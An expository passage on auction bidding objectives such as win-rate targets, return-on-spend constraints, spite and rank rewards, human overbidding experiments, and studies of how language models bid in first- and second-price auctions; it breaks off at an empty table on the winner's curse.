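Google offers a bidding strategy with close to a pure win-rate objective. According to Google's *About Target impression share bidding*, advertisers choose how often they want their ads to appear and whether they want them anywhere in the search results, among the top ads, or first among the top ads. In Google's example, an advertiser asks for the first position 65% of the time, and the software sets bids to help achieve this. Search Engine Land's *Google releases Target Impression Share, its latest Smart Bidding strategy* described the aim as a larger share of impressions "against the competition".

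The settings described on Google's developer page *TargetImpressionShare* include a ceiling on the price per click but no value for an impression. Google also lets advertisers set one target for several campaigns. In its advertising tool Search Ads 360, Google has deprecated older strategies that aimed for a particular position.

In a second-price auction for a single slot, a constant bid is the cheapest way to win a given share of auctions, by the same argument as for the budget. To win 65% of auctions against one rival that bids its value, the agent has to bid 0.65. It has to bid 0.81 against two such rivals and 0.90 against four.

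If two advertisers each ask their agents for the first position in 65% of the same auctions, they cannot both succeed, so each agent would keep raising its bid until one of them reached its limit. An observer might take this for spite, though neither agent's objective includes the other's profit.

### A required return on spending

Other advertisers care about what they win as well as how often. Aggarwal and colleagues describe products that maximise sales or sign-ups while keeping the average cost of each below a target. In general form, the agent maximises the total value it wins, Σv_j x_j, subject to

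Σ v_j x_j ≥ τ Σ p_j x_j,

where τ is the least value it must get for each unit of money spent. With a multiplier μ on this constraint, the agent maximises

Σ x_j ((1 + μ)v_j − μτp_j).

The agent should win whenever p_j is below (1 + μ)/(μτ) times its value, so in a second-price auction it bids that multiple of its value. If it only has to break even, τ = 1 and the multiple is 1 + 1/μ, which is always above 1.

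A profit-seeker stops buying when the next item costs as much as it is worth. The return-constrained agent also buys some items at a loss, because the profit from its cheap wins lets it do so and still meet its target return. Against one rival that bids its value, an agent that also bids its value wins 2 units of value for every 1 it spends. If its target is only 1.5, it can raise all its bids to 1.58 times value, bidding 0.95 for an item worth 0.6. It then wins 30% more value, but its spending rises by 73% and its profit falls from 0.167 to 0.144 per auction.

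A target above 2 would make the same agent bid below its value. More competition also lowers its bids, because it reduces the return from bidding one's value. With a target of 1.5, the agent bids 1.58 times its value when there are two bidders, its value when there are three, and 0.83 times its value when there are five. A break-even target doesn't limit its bids against a single truthful rival, because even winning every auction costs no more than the items are worth on average.

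Aggarwal and colleagues also consider an agent that maximizes its value v minus λ times its payment, where λ is between 0 and 1. Without a budget or a required return, the agent bids v/λ in a second-price auction, so if it counts only half of what it pays (λ = 1/2), it bids twice its value.

*A Field Guide for Pacing Budget and ROS Constraints* (2023) notes that bidding the same multiple of every value is optimal only in a truthful auction, where a profit-seeker would bid its value. In a first-price auction, the agent instead multiplies its value and then shades its bid as a profit-seeker with that multiplied value would. It treats the item worth 0.6 as worth 0.95 and bids 0.47 against a rival that bids half its value.

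The rule can fail even in second-price auctions if the advertisers' values are related. The second-highest bid, which sets the price, then also carries information about what the item is worth. *Autobidding with Interdependent Values* (Banchio, Bhawalkar and colleagues, 2025) shows that a bidder could do better by accounting for the gap between the two highest bids.

Some apparent overbidding by advertising software could come from bad predictions rather than its objective. The agent described in *Auto-bidding under Return-on-Spend Constraints with Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) does not know an item's value when it bids and may learn it only after a delay, so it has to bid on a prediction. A bidder whose prediction is too high is more likely to win.

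### The highest return on investment

Agents bid high when they must reach a given return and low when they maximise it. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2024), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, study bidders who earn (v − p)/p when they win an item worth v at price p, and nothing when they lose. They argue that this fits the firms that bid on behalf of advertisers, because an advertiser hands over a fixed budget, expects none of it back, and compares firms by the return they achieve.

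In a second-price auction, such a bidder still bids its value, because its bid does not affect the price it pays and the ratio is positive when the price is below its value and negative when the price is above it.

In a first-price auction the ratio makes a low price much more attractive. Against a rival that bids half its value, a bid of b wins with probability 2b, so the expected return is 2b × (v − b)/b = 2(v − b). This falls as the bid rises, and the best bid is the lowest one allowed. Bichler and colleagues therefore include a minimum price r. For two bidders, they derive the equilibrium bid

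b(v) = v/(1 + ln(v/r)).

With a minimum price of r = 0.05 and a value of v = 0.6, the bid is 0.17, compared with 0.30 for a profit-seeker. With n ≥ 3 bidders, the bid approaches (n − 2)v/(n − 1) as the minimum price approaches zero, which is what a profit-seeker would bid with one fewer bidder.

This reduces revenue in the first-price auction. With three bidders who maximise return, Bichler and colleagues calculate revenue of 0.344 in the first-price auction and 0.502 in the second-price auction. With three who maximise profit, the figures are 0.496 and 0.497. If one of two bidders maximises return and the other maximises profit, the first-price auction can still earn 30% less than the second-price auction.

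Learning algorithms then developed their own bids over 10 million rounds. Three standard algorithms ended with first-price revenue between 0.349 and 0.355, close to the equilibrium figure. A version of Q-learning reached 0.406, still well below its second-price revenue of 0.492.

Low bids in a first-price auction are therefore not enough to show collusion. The published version of *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* proves that return-maximisers bid below profit-seekers for a wide range of value distributions. It also notes that this result does not make collusion unlikely in real advertising markets, where supply and demand keep changing and nobody can directly observe what bidders are maximising.

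A small change to the reward reverses the result. If the agent's reward for a win is v/p instead of (v − p)/p, it gets a bonus of 1 for each win, which equals the highest possible value in the example. The reward for winning is then positive at any price. Bichler and colleagues show that with this reward and no budget, it is an equilibrium in both formats for everyone to bid the maximum allowed.

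### Profit minus rivals' profit

A designer who wants an agent to beat its rivals has to decide how much weight to give the rivals' profits. Vetsikas and Jennings point out that, with n bidders, subtracting the rivals' average profit from the agent's own gives each rival's profit a spite weight of 1/(n − 1), while subtracting their total profit gives it a weight of 1. The two weights are equal only when there is one rival.

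An agent that wants to beat the average rival has a spite weight of α = 1/(n − 1), so the spite formulas give it a first-price bid of nv/(n + 1). A profit-seeker would bid the same if there were one more bidder. In a second-price auction, the agent bids its value plus 1/(n + 1) of the distance between that value and 1. With a value of 0.6, it bids 0.73 against one rival, 0.70 against two and 0.67 against four, while an agent with a fixed spite weight of 1 bids 0.73 in all three cases.

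When several identical items are sold at the lowest winning bid, an agent trying to beat the average rival bids the same amount however many items there are. The formula of Vetsikas and Jennings again gives nv/(n + 1). A profit-seeker bids less when more items are for sale. With six bidders and a value of 0.6, it bids 0.48 for one of two items and 0.40 for one of four, while the agent trying to beat the average rival bids 0.51 in both cases.

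Vetsikas and Jennings had agents with different spite weights compete in simulated auctions of two items. Agents that maximised their lead over the average rival always earned more than their opponents, but more aggressive bidding reduced everyone's profits. When all but one of the agents were highly spiteful, the less spiteful one earned much more than the rest. They conclude that trying to beat the competition is more effective than self-interest, which is true only if success means finishing ahead rather than earning as much as possible.

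### A reward for final rank

Vetsikas and Jennings recommend this weight for contests such as the Trading Agent Competition, a tournament for trading programs. However, most contests reward only the order of the final scores, not the gaps between them, so the best bid depends on the current score, which their objective does not include.

Two agents are in the last auction of a contest that gives the whole prize to the one with the higher total profit. The auction is first-price. One agent values the item at 0.3, and its rival bids half its own value, as a profit-seeker would. If that agent leads by L and wins with a bid of b, it finishes ahead as long as 0.3 − b + L is positive. It should therefore bid just under 0.3 + L, though it never needs to bid more than 0.5, the rival's highest possible bid.

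| Lead before the last auction | Best bid, just under | Chance of finishing first |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.2 |
| −0.1 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.6 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.8 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 1 |

A profit-seeker would bid 0.15 in every row. An agent in front bids more than the item is worth because it can spend its lead to keep the item from its rival. An agent 0.2 behind bids less than a profit-seeker because only a win at a very low price would put it in front. If it is 0.3 or more behind, no bid can put it in front. If it leads by more than 0.5, its rival cannot catch up by winning, so the agent can lose first place only by paying so much for the item that it uses up its whole lead. Any bid below 0.3 + L is then safe.

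When the scores are level, the best bid is almost exactly what a spiteful agent with α = 1 would choose against the same rival. The same should be true earlier in a long, close contest, because gaining one unit then improves the agent's chances of winning about as much as its rival losing one. As the end approaches, the best bid depends more on the score, and a fixed spite weight predicts it less accurately.

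In a second-price auction, an agent's best replies to a rival that bids its value also include bidding its own value plus its lead, though other bids are often just as good. An agent that is behind can finish first only by winning at a low price. Bidding higher does not raise that price, so bidding far too much does not reduce its chance of finishing first.

With several agents, the rivals just ahead and just behind matter most to an agent. It has little reason to reduce the profit of a rival it can no longer catch, so its spite would be selective, like that of the bidders in Chen and Kempe's model. Its targets would change as the scores changed.

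Vetsikas and Jennings report that entrants in the Trading Agent Competition tend to bid high for scarce goods. They attribute this partly to the value of the goods and partly to a desire to outperform opponents. We cannot tell from high bids alone whether that desire works like spite, a win bonus or a concern for rank.

### Agents with different aims

Agents in a real market may not all have the same objective. Suppose that in a first-price auction one agent bids half its value and the other bids two thirds, as it would in an equilibrium between two spiteful bidders with α = 1. The aggressive agent earns more than its rival (0.135 on average against 0.125), but both earn less than the 0.167 they would have earned if both had bid half.

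Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025), in *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, prove that the more aggressive agent comes out ahead in this setting as long as it bids less than about 0.73 of its value, which corresponds to a spite parameter α of about 1.7. They also show that the other agent gains little from learning how its rival bids, because its best reply is still to bid half its own value, capped at the rival's highest possible bid.

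Their own model concerns attitudes to risk, not spite. A risk-averse bidder prefers a smaller but more likely profit, so it bids higher in a first-price auction. When both bidders know that one is moderately risk-averse and the other is not, the risk-averse one earns 0.160 and the other 0.154. These figures do not apply to spite, because risk aversion and spite lead to different equilibrium conditions when the bidders differ.

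Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels then let the owners of two agents choose how their agents treat risk. Although the owners care only about profit, in first-price auctions each picks the most risk-seeking setting available rather than a profit-maximising agent. Both agents then bid lower, accepting a smaller chance of winning for a larger profit if they win, and each owner earns 0.185 instead of 0.167. Profits rise because each agent adapts to the other's setting. If the rival did not respond, an agent that bid lower would earn less.

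The same payoff tables lead to the opposite result when the owners want to beat each other. If each owner can choose any listed setting from risk-neutral to strongly risk-averse, each does best with the most risk-averse agent, whatever the other chooses. Both therefore choose that agent and earn the same profit, only 0.143 each.

### Signatures of each aim

The table shows how far each aim moves a bid from the profit-seeking level in auctions with two bidders. That level is half of value in the first-price auction and full value in the second-price auction. The figures for spite, the win bonus and return on investment assume that both bidders have the same aim. The others are best replies to a profit-seeking rival. The budget is 0.08 per auction, and the minimum price for the return-maximiser is 0.05.

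| Aim | First-price, value 0.2 | First-price, value 0.8 | Second-price, value 0.2 | Second-price, value 0.8 | Effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit minus rivals' total profit (α = 1) | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.27 | +0.07 | Excess shrinks in first-price, unchanged in second-price |
| Profit minus average rival's profit | +0.03 | +0.13 | +0.27 | +0.07 | Excess shrinks in both |
| Profit plus 0.1 for each win | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | Unchanged in both |
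| Most wins within a budget | +0.10 | −0.20 | +0.20 | −0.40 | Constant bid rises in both |
| Most value at a return of at least 1.5 | +0.06 | +0.10 | +0.12 | +0.46 | Excess shrinks, then becomes a shortfall |
| Highest return on investment | −0.02 | −0.19 | 0 | 0 | Shortfall shrinks in first-price, none in second-price |
| Final rank, when 0.1 ahead in the last auction | +0.20 | +0.10 | +0.10 | +0.10 | Depends on the rivals' scores |

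## How can spite be told apart from error and caution?

That table omits two causes of high bids, misunderstanding the auction and disliking risk. Economists have long disagreed about how much of people's overbidding is due to each of these and how much to spite. The experiments they devised to settle the question can be run on software agents with few changes.

### How people bid

In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) had business and economics students bid for an imaginary item. They drew each student's value at random between $0 and $28.30, and the winner kept the difference between value and price. In second-price auctions with five bidders, 67% of bids were above value, 27% were within five cents of it and 6% were below. With ten bidders, 58% were above value. Practice helped little, as only 2 of the 21 students ended a session by bidding exactly their value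 for five or more rounds in a row.

Kagel and Levin call this overbidding an easy mistake to make. A higher bid wins more often, and because the winner pays somebody else's bid, bidding more can seem to cost nothing. Bidders seldom learn otherwise from experience, because they rarely lose money. With five bidders, the winner lost money about a quarter of the time, so each bidder's overall chance of a loss was only 5%. The mistake is easier to see in a clock auction, where anyone who stays in beyond their value and then wins is certain to lose money. In an earlier experiment by Kagel, Harstad and Levin, people learned after a few rounds to leave clock auctions when the price reached their value.

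The way overbids vary with value also counts against spite. In the line that Kagel and Levin fitted to the second-price bids, the average overbid with five bidders is about $1.36 and differs little between low and high values. For spite to produce that average, α would have to be about 0.12, and the overbid would then shrink from $2.70 at the lowest value to nothing at the highest. A constant overbid looks more like the effect of a bonus for winning, but a bonus should raise bids in clock auctions too.

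### Why first-price bids cannot settle it

Like spite, risk aversion raises first-price bids. In a common model, a surplus of t is worth t^ρ to the bidder, where ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 1 the bidder is risk-neutral, and at ρ = 1/2 a surplus has to be four times as large to be worth twice as much.

With two bidders and values uniform between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v that bids as if its value were x expects

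x(v − b(x))^ρ.

In equilibrium this must be largest at x = v, which requires

(1/ρ)(v − b(v)) = v·b′(v).

The condition for a spiteful bidder was (1 + α)(v − b(v)) = v·b′(v). The condition for a risk-averse bidder is identical when ρ = 1/(1 + α), and Morgan and colleagues prove that this holds for any number of bidders and any distribution of values. They cite a two-bidder experiment by Holt and Sherman in which bids rose by 0.667 for each unit of value. Spite with α = 1 and risk aversion with ρ = 1/2 both predict a slope of two thirds, so more data of the same kind would not help to choose between them.

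In a second-price auction, a profit-seeker does best by bidding its value, whatever its attitude to risk, so caution cannot explain the overbids that Kagel and Levin found there. They also invented a third-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays the third-highest bid. Profit-seekers should bid above value in this format (0.80 for a value of 0.6, with five bidders), and risk aversion should lower their bids. With five bidders, 61% of bids were below the risk-neutral equilibrium, which is consistent with caution, but with ten bidders, 60% were above it. Kagel and Levin suggest a mixture of caution and error, because the effect of caution in this format shrinks as the number of bidders grows.

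Revenue also helps distinguish spite from caution, because spite should make a second-price auction earn more than a first-price auction, while risk aversion should do the reverse. In Kagel and Levin's experiment, the first-price auction earned significantly more with five bidders, and revenue did not differ significantly with ten. So spite was probably not the main influence on these bids, though it could have had a weaker effect alongside caution.

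### Revealing the rivals' values

In a second-price auction, information about rivals is useful to a spiteful bidder but not to a profit-seeker. If a spiteful bidder knows that a rival values the item at 90, it can bid 89 and raise the rival's price with little risk of winning.

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals’ types in standard auctions*, tested this with 40 students in second-price auctions and another 40 in first-price auctions. Groups of four bid in three auctions in a row, and each student kept the same value, on a scale of 0 to 100 tokens, throughout. In the first auction they knew only their own value, in the second they also knew one rival's, and in the third they knew all four. They saw no results until they had finished all three.

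In the second-price format, students overbid 14% of the time before learning that their only rival had a higher value than they did, and 32% of the time afterwards. Among those who learned that their rival had a lower value, the share fell from 14% to 12%. Since the same people were bidding with the same values, the new information must have caused the change.

The overbids also clustered just below the rival's value, where a spiteful bidder would place them. When bidders just behind a rival overbid, 19% of their bids were exactly one token below the rival's value, and another 17% were two to five tokens below. Only 10% were above it, so a desire to win at any price can explain few of the overbids. In a questionnaire that suggested no reasons, 24 of the 40 students said they had overbid, and half of those said they did it to reduce the winner's earnings. People differed widely, though. Eight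 never overbid when they were just behind a rival, while one did so 70% of the time, nearly always by bidding one token below the rival's value.

Some of the overbidding in this experiment still looks like error. When bidders just behind a rival overbid, 45% of their overbids were six or more tokens below the rival's value, so these bidders forwent much of the harm they could have done. In the third auction, the bidders with the two lowest values also overbid, even though their bids were unlikely to affect the price. Andreoni and colleagues attribute these overbids to mistakes.

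*Spite and Counter-Spite in Auctions* (Nishimura, Cason and colleagues, 2007; published in a journal in 2011 as *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions*) studied auctions between two bidders who knew each other's values. The bidder with the lower value bid above that value about half the time, and did so more often in second-price auctions than in clock auctions. These patterns disappeared when values were private.

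A fixed spite weight does not fit these results well. The formulas of Morgan and colleagues predict overbidding with private values too, and with two bidders they predict the same bids in both formats. Nishimura and colleagues instead propose that bidders become more spiteful towards a rival who treats them spitefully. Suppose two bidders value an item at 5 and 10, and the weaker bidder bids 9. The stronger bidder can retaliate by bidding 7, which gives up a profit of 1 but makes the weaker bidder pay 7 for something worth 5. In a clock auction, the rising price reduces the profit the stronger bidder would give up, so it is willing to retaliate earlier, and the weaker bidder has more reason to stop. But Kagel and Levin's explanation also predicts less overbidding in clock auctions, so this difference alone does not show that retaliation was the cause.

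Cooper and Fang (2008), in *Understanding Overbidding in Second Price Auctions*, gave bidders imprecise information about a rival's value, or let them buy it. Large overbids were more common when bidders thought the rival's value was much higher than their own, which fits spite. Small and medium overbids were more common when bidders thought the two values were close, which Cooper and Fang attribute to a form of enjoyment in winning. Averaging all the overbids would hide this difference.

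### Measuring spite directly

Overbidding usually risks winning at a loss. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, removed that risk. In their experiment, 48 students each took part in 16 auctions with three bidders. Everyone made a first bid, the experimenters announced the highest, and everyone then made a final bid no lower than their first. The highest final bidder won and paid the second-highest final bid. If the announced bid was 100, a student who was behind could bid 99 without risk of winning and take away almost all of the winner's discount. Losers could buy an identical item afterwards at a fixed price, so they often had no reason to try to win. Winners could not tell whether spite had raised their price.

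In 383 cases, a student made a final bid that was not an attempt to win. In nearly 70% of these, the student either left the bid unchanged or raised it as far as was safe. Of the 45 students who were in this position at least once, five always did the maximum harm and six never did any. Kimbrough and Reiss compared final bids with values and found that students raising their bids to their values for ordinary reasons did not explain the pattern.

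The linear payoff of Morgan and colleagues implies these extreme choices. When harm is free, a bidder with any positive α should do as much of it as possible, whether α is 0.01 or 1. The experiment therefore detects spite but doesn't measure its strength. To measure that, an experimenter has to charge for the harm. A bidder that can pay c to reduce a rival's surplus by 1 should do so whenever c is below α.

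Kirchkamp and Mill (2019), in *Spite vs. risk*, looked for a format in which spite and caution push bids in opposite directions. They chose the second-price all-pay auction, where the higher of two bidders gets the item but both pay the lower bid. With uniform values, a risk-neutral bidder who cares only about profit and has value 0.6 bids 0.32, while a spiteful bidder with α = 1/2 bids 0.70. Risk aversion lowers the bid at every value, while spite raises it except at very high values.

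Of Kirchkamp and Mill's 244 participants, 138 bid in this format. They overbid for most values and underbid for the highest, as the theory of spite predicts. The best-fitting spite weight was 0.66, while a model with risk aversion instead of spite did not improve on the risk-neutral model. Separate tasks measured each participant's spite and attitude to risk. Participants who were more spiteful bid more, and those who were more risk-averse bid less, as the theory predicts.

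The other 106 participants bid in first-price auctions, where neither measure predicted how much a person overbid on average. In a more detailed analysis, more spiteful people raised their bids less steeply with value, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. The measures of spite also agreed poorly with one another. Scores on two tasks in which people could reduce another person's earnings had a correlation of only 0.14, and in one of the tasks just 18% of people did any harm. A spite weight estimated in one setting may therefore predict behaviour in another poorly.

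### How much is misunderstanding?

Error remains a serious explanation for overbidding, because even a bidder indifferent to its rivals can bid mistakenly in a second-price auction. *Optimistic Irrationality and Overbidding in Private Value Auctions* (Georganas, Levin and McGee, 2016) proposes a model of "optimistically irrational" bidders to explain why overbids outnumber underbids.

If overbidding is an error, it should decline as people learn. In Andreoni and colleagues' first auctions, underbids fell from 9% of bids overall to 3% in the last ten rounds, but overbids fell only from 15% to 12%. In the second and third auctions, overbids did not fall at all. This persistence fits spite, but it could also reflect the weak feedback that Kagel and Levin describe. *Learning and the possibility of losing own money reduce overbidding* (2019) reports that both factors reduce overbidding. The effect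 of learning points to error, but the effect of risking one's own money is harder to interpret, because a person who cares more about their own losses would also give relatively less weight to a rival's gains.

Misunderstanding explains overbidding better than spite does in ordinary second-price auctions, where people know only their own values and overbid by about the same amount at every value. But spite, unlike misunderstanding, explains why people overbid more after learning that a rival has a higher value, and why so many of their bids stop just short of the rival's value.

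### Tests for an artificial bidder

A researcher can check whether a language model understands the auction by asking what it would earn from several bids, given the rival's bid. If it answers correctly and still overbids, it probably has not simply misread the rules. For a learning algorithm, the reward formula shows whether a rival's profit affects its reward. If it does not, the algorithm overbids either because it has not finished learning or because overbidding benefits it later.

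Morgan and colleagues suggested isolating concern for a rival's earnings by comparing two groups. In one, each participant would face a person who must bid half of their own value and keeps any profit. In the other, each would face a computer that follows the same rule. The chance of winning at any bid is the same in both groups, so risk aversion should not make bids differ, but spite should raise bids against people. For a language model, the prompt could describe the same rival either as a trader who keeps the profit or as a script that earns nothing. Another option is to change the auction. Under the rules in Bartling and Netzer's *An Externality-Robust Auction* (2014), a bidder that departs from equilibrium cannot affect the others' payoffs.

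Morgan and colleagues also proposed comparing the same person's bids in first-price and second-price auctions. Kirchkamp and Mill could not do this because each participant bid in only one of their two formats. With software agents, a researcher can easily make the comparison by putting identical copies of an agent, with no memory of earlier rounds, into both formats.

Kirchkamp and Mill measured people's spite but did not assign it, so their evidence is correlational. A researcher can assign spite to software by writing α into the reward or the instructions, then check whether the tests recover that value before using them on an agent whose aims are unknown.

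The table lists what each explanation predicts on its own. A real agent may combine them.

| Test | Spite | Risk aversion | Misunderstanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-price bids at several values | Above value, most at low values | Equal to value | Often above value, by a similar amount throughout |
| Reveal that a rival has a higher value (second-price) | Bid rises towards the rival's value | No change | No systematic change |
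| Offer to raise a rival's price at no cost or risk | Raises it as far as possible | No reason to raise it | No reason to raise it if the offer is clear |
| Charge for each unit of harm to a rival | Pays up to α | Refuses | Refuses if the offer is clear |
| Replace the rival with one that earns nothing but bids the same | Overbid disappears | No change | No change |
| Same agent in first-price and second-price auctions | One α fits both | Overbids only in first-price | No fixed relation |
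| Two-bidder clock auction in place of sealed second-price | Leaves at its sealed bid | Leaves at value | Leaves closer to value |
| Second-price all-pay auction | Higher bids, except at very high values | Lower bids | No clear prediction |
| Practice with clear feedback (second-price) | Overbid persists | Bids stay at value | Overbid shrinks |

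## Do language models overbid when told to maximise profit?

Shah and colleagues ran auctions in which three copies of the same language model bid against one another. Each copy could bid only once and was told to maximise its expected profit. The September 2026 version of their paper compares GPT-4o (August 2024), Claude 3.5 Haiku (October 2024), Gemini 2.0 Flash (February 2025), GPT-5-mini (August 2025) and Llama-3-8B (April 2024). GPT-5-mini is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before it answers. Llama-3-8B is much smaller than GPT-4o.

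The seven formats combine different auction rules with three kinds of value. Independent values run from 0 to 49. Related values add a shared part between 0 and 29 to a private part between 0 and 20, so a bidder with a high value can expect its rivals to have high values too. Common values are the same for everyone, but each bidder sees only a noisy estimate. The clock auctions use related values, and bidders learn when a rival leaves in the open clock but not in the closed one.

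Shah and colleagues score the bids in each format by

deviation = 100 × (average of |b − b\*|) / (average of b\*),

where b is the bid and b\* is the benchmark. For private values, the benchmark is two thirds of value in the first-price auction, which has three bidders, and full value in the second-price and clock auctions. A score of 10 means that bids miss the benchmark by 10% of its average size. For common values, the comparison rests on profits.

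| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | GPT-5-mini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-price, independent values | 24.8 | 27.6 | 24.1 | 27.1 | 0.1 | 38.2 |
| Second-price, independent values | 5.7 | 8.7 | 9.7 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 54.9 |
| Second-price, related values | 9.3 | 10.7 | 9.6 | 8.0 | 1.4 | 53.1 |
| Open clock, related values | 3.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 | – | – | – |
| Closed clock, related values | 5.8 | 0.5 | – | 1.3 | – | – |
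| First-price, common value | 47.6 | 60.0 | 54.1 | 59.5 | 30.2 | 53.7 |
| Second-price, common value | 18.2 | 40.6 | 27.2 | 30.9 | 14.8 | 32.3 |

The figures for people are approximate because Shah and colleagues reconstructed them from summary statistics of older experiments. A dash marks a format with fewer than ten usable bids. GPT-5-mini has no usable bids in the clock auctions because it output the right strategy at the start and never went through the price steps.

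### Too high in one format, too low in another

The score treats bids above and below the benchmark alike, so Shah and colleagues also looked at the bids more than 2% away from it. This table gives the percentage of those bids that were too high. It leaves out GPT-5-mini, which made very few bids that far from the benchmark.

| Format | People | GPT-4o | Claude | Gemini | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
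| First-price, independent values | 68 | 86 | 98 | 90 | 18 |
| Second-price, independent values | 92 | 19 | 67 | 0 | 6 |
| Second-price, related values | 80 | 8 | 30 | 0 | 7 |

In the second-price auctions, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash mostly bid below value, which neither spite, caution nor enjoyment of winning predicts. Any of these three motives would fit the first row taken alone.

The size of GPT-4o's bids supports the same conclusion. In *Engineering Simplicity*, Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026) found that, over many versions of the prompt, GPT-4o bid an average of 0.82 times its value in first-price auctions and 0.88 times in second-price auctions. By the formula of Morgan and colleagues, three bidders would bid 0.82 times their value in a first-price auction if α were about 1.3. With that α, a bidder with value 0.6 should bid 0.74 in a second-price auction, but GPT-4o's average ratio gives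 a bid of 0.53.

A much simpler rule, bidding somewhat less than the item is worth in every auction, accounts for both results. A bidder that always offered 85% of its value would score 27.5 in the first-price auction, where 85% is too high, and 15 in the second-price auction, where it is too low. With independent values, GPT-4o scored 27.6 in the first-price auction and 8.7 in the second-price auction.

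Claude 3.5 Haiku was the only model whose errors in second-price auctions with independent values were mostly overbids. But a single spite weight doesn't fit both its first-price and second-price bids either. Its first-price score of 24.1, with nearly all the errors upwards, would require an α of about 1.4. Even if all its second-price errors had been overbids, its score of 9.7 there would imply an α of only 0.12. Claude also didn't overbid consistently in second-price auctions. When values were related, 70% of its errors were underbids, although the payment rule was the same and the best bid was still its value. In Zhu and colleagues' main second-price auctions, its bids averaged $0.50 below value.

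Practice did not correct GPT-4o's bids. Shah and colleagues had it play 15 rounds and showed it the results of earlier ones. Its average deviation was 25% in both the first five and the last five first-price rounds, and its second-price bids did not improve significantly. In people, continued overbidding after practice is some evidence of spite. It is weaker evidence in a language model, which can repeat an error for just as long without that motive.

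### What the bidders wrote

Zhu and colleagues asked each bidder to write a short plan before bidding, so they could compare its stated strategy with its bid. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B (March 2025). Each auction again had three bidders, with values in whole dollars from $0 to $49. In the ordinary second-price auction, all four models bid below value on average, by $0.50 for Claude, $1.60 for Gemini, $3.30 for GPT-4o and $5.30 for Gemma.

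They then sorted 14,073 second-price plans by their wording. The most common plan was to bid slightly below value to preserve a profit margin. GPT-4o, with a value of $34, bid $33.90 and wrote, "Bid just below my value to maximize my profit if I win." Such shading makes sense only when the winner pays its own bid. Shading was the main strategy in 63% of Gemini's plans, 38% of GPT-4o's and 37% of Claude's. Gemma more often wrote about avoiding overpayment.

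GPT-4o stated that it would bid below value in 66% of its plans for first-price auctions, 68% for second-price auctions and 60% for third-price auctions. A profit-seeking bidder should bid above value in a third-price auction, so GPT-4o largely used the same strategy regardless of the payment rule.

The largest errors came from plans that did not clearly tie the bid to the bidder's value. These bids averaged $4.84 below value and included three quarters of Gemma's bids. Many of Gemma's plans described the bid as cautious or conservative.

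Where a plan named a dollar amount, the bid almost always matched it, with a correlation of at least 0.97 for each model. Plans are therefore a good guide to what these models will bid, but a poorer guide to what they understand. When Zhu and colleagues added a reminder that a bid decides whether the bidder wins and not what it pays, the average error fell from $3.20 to $1.95, yet none of the 600 plans repeated the point. A prompt to consider the worst case raised the share of plans that discussed worst cases from 2% to 43%, but produced no detectable overall improvement in the bids.

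None of the common strategies involved reducing a rival's profit. Zhu and colleagues had no category for spite, so their count could have missed occasional spiteful remarks. But thinking about rivals did not make these models bid more aggressively. When the researchers asked some bidders to consider what their rivals would do, the average bid fell from $2.67 below value to $3.04 below. It fell to $3.47 below when they asked what the rivals expected the bidder to do.

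Instructions about risk changed bids substantially, although a bidder's attitude to risk should not affect bids in a second-price auction with private values. Models told to be risk-averse bid $4.71 below value on average. Claude bid $8.40 above value when told to seek risk. The usual test for caution assumes that the bidder understands the auction, but in these models the word "cautious" seems to have lowered bids and "risk-seeking" to have raised them simply by association. A researcher who finds a language model overbidding should therefore check the prompt for words associated with high bids before looking for a motive.

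### Newer models

The newer models that Zhu and colleagues tested had largely lost the tendency to shade every bid. These were GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini (both August 2025), Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) and Claude Sonnet 5 (2026). In ordinary second-price auctions, their bids differed from value by an average of only three cents. A proof that bidding one's value is the best strategy was the main content of 55% of GPT-5's plans and 43% of Claude Sonnet 5's, compared with at most 1.2% for any of the four older models.

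Claude Sonnet 5 could still make large errors when the wording of the prompt changed. In one version of the prompt, the highest bid by any other player set the bidder's "price to win". This is the second-price rule in different words, but Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70. In 145 plans, it worked out the equilibrium for a first-price auction instead and bid two thirds of its value. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average error rose from $0.12 to $2.24, while GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini still bid correctly.

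Like GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 5 bid too low because it applied first-price reasoning to a second-price auction. It differed from GPT-4o in making this mistake only under unusual wording, and in doing the mathematics for a first-price auction correctly.

### The winner's curse

Common-value auctions are harder because winning gives a bidder information about the item. For example, in an experiment by Avery and Kagel, which *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) analyses, two bidders each see a number between 1 and 4, with every number equally likely. They then bid in a second-price auction for an item worth the sum of the two numbers.

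A bidder who sees x might reason that the other bidder's number averages 2.5, and so bid x + 2.5. Suppose both bidders do this and the loser's number is y. The winner gets an item worth x + y and pays y + 2.5, so its profit is x − 2.5, and it loses money whenever its number is below 2.5. It overlooked that it wins only when the other number is lower than its own, so the item is worth less on average than it thought. Economists call this the winner's curse. In equilibrium each bidder bids twice its own number, and the winner's profit is x − y, which is always positive. Avery and Kagel's inexperienced bidders bid about 1.13x + 2.64, which is close to x + 2.5.

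In Shah and colleagues' common-value auctions, all five models deviated more from equilibrium under first-price than second-price rules, as people do. Even GPT-5-mini, which was almost perfect with private values, had deviation scores of 30% under first-price rules and 15% under second-price rules. These percentages are less reliable than the ones for private values, because the first-price equilibrium formula in the paper's appendix is exact only for estimates at least 20 above the lowest possible value and at least 20 below the highest. No estimate meets that condition, since the item was always worth between 20 and 29.

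Winning bidders' profits are better evidence because they do not depend on an equilibrium formula. Shah and colleagues report them for GPT-4o with four to seven bidders.

| Bidders | First-price: winner's average profit | First-price: winners who made a profit | Second-price: winner's average profit | Second-price: winners who made a profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
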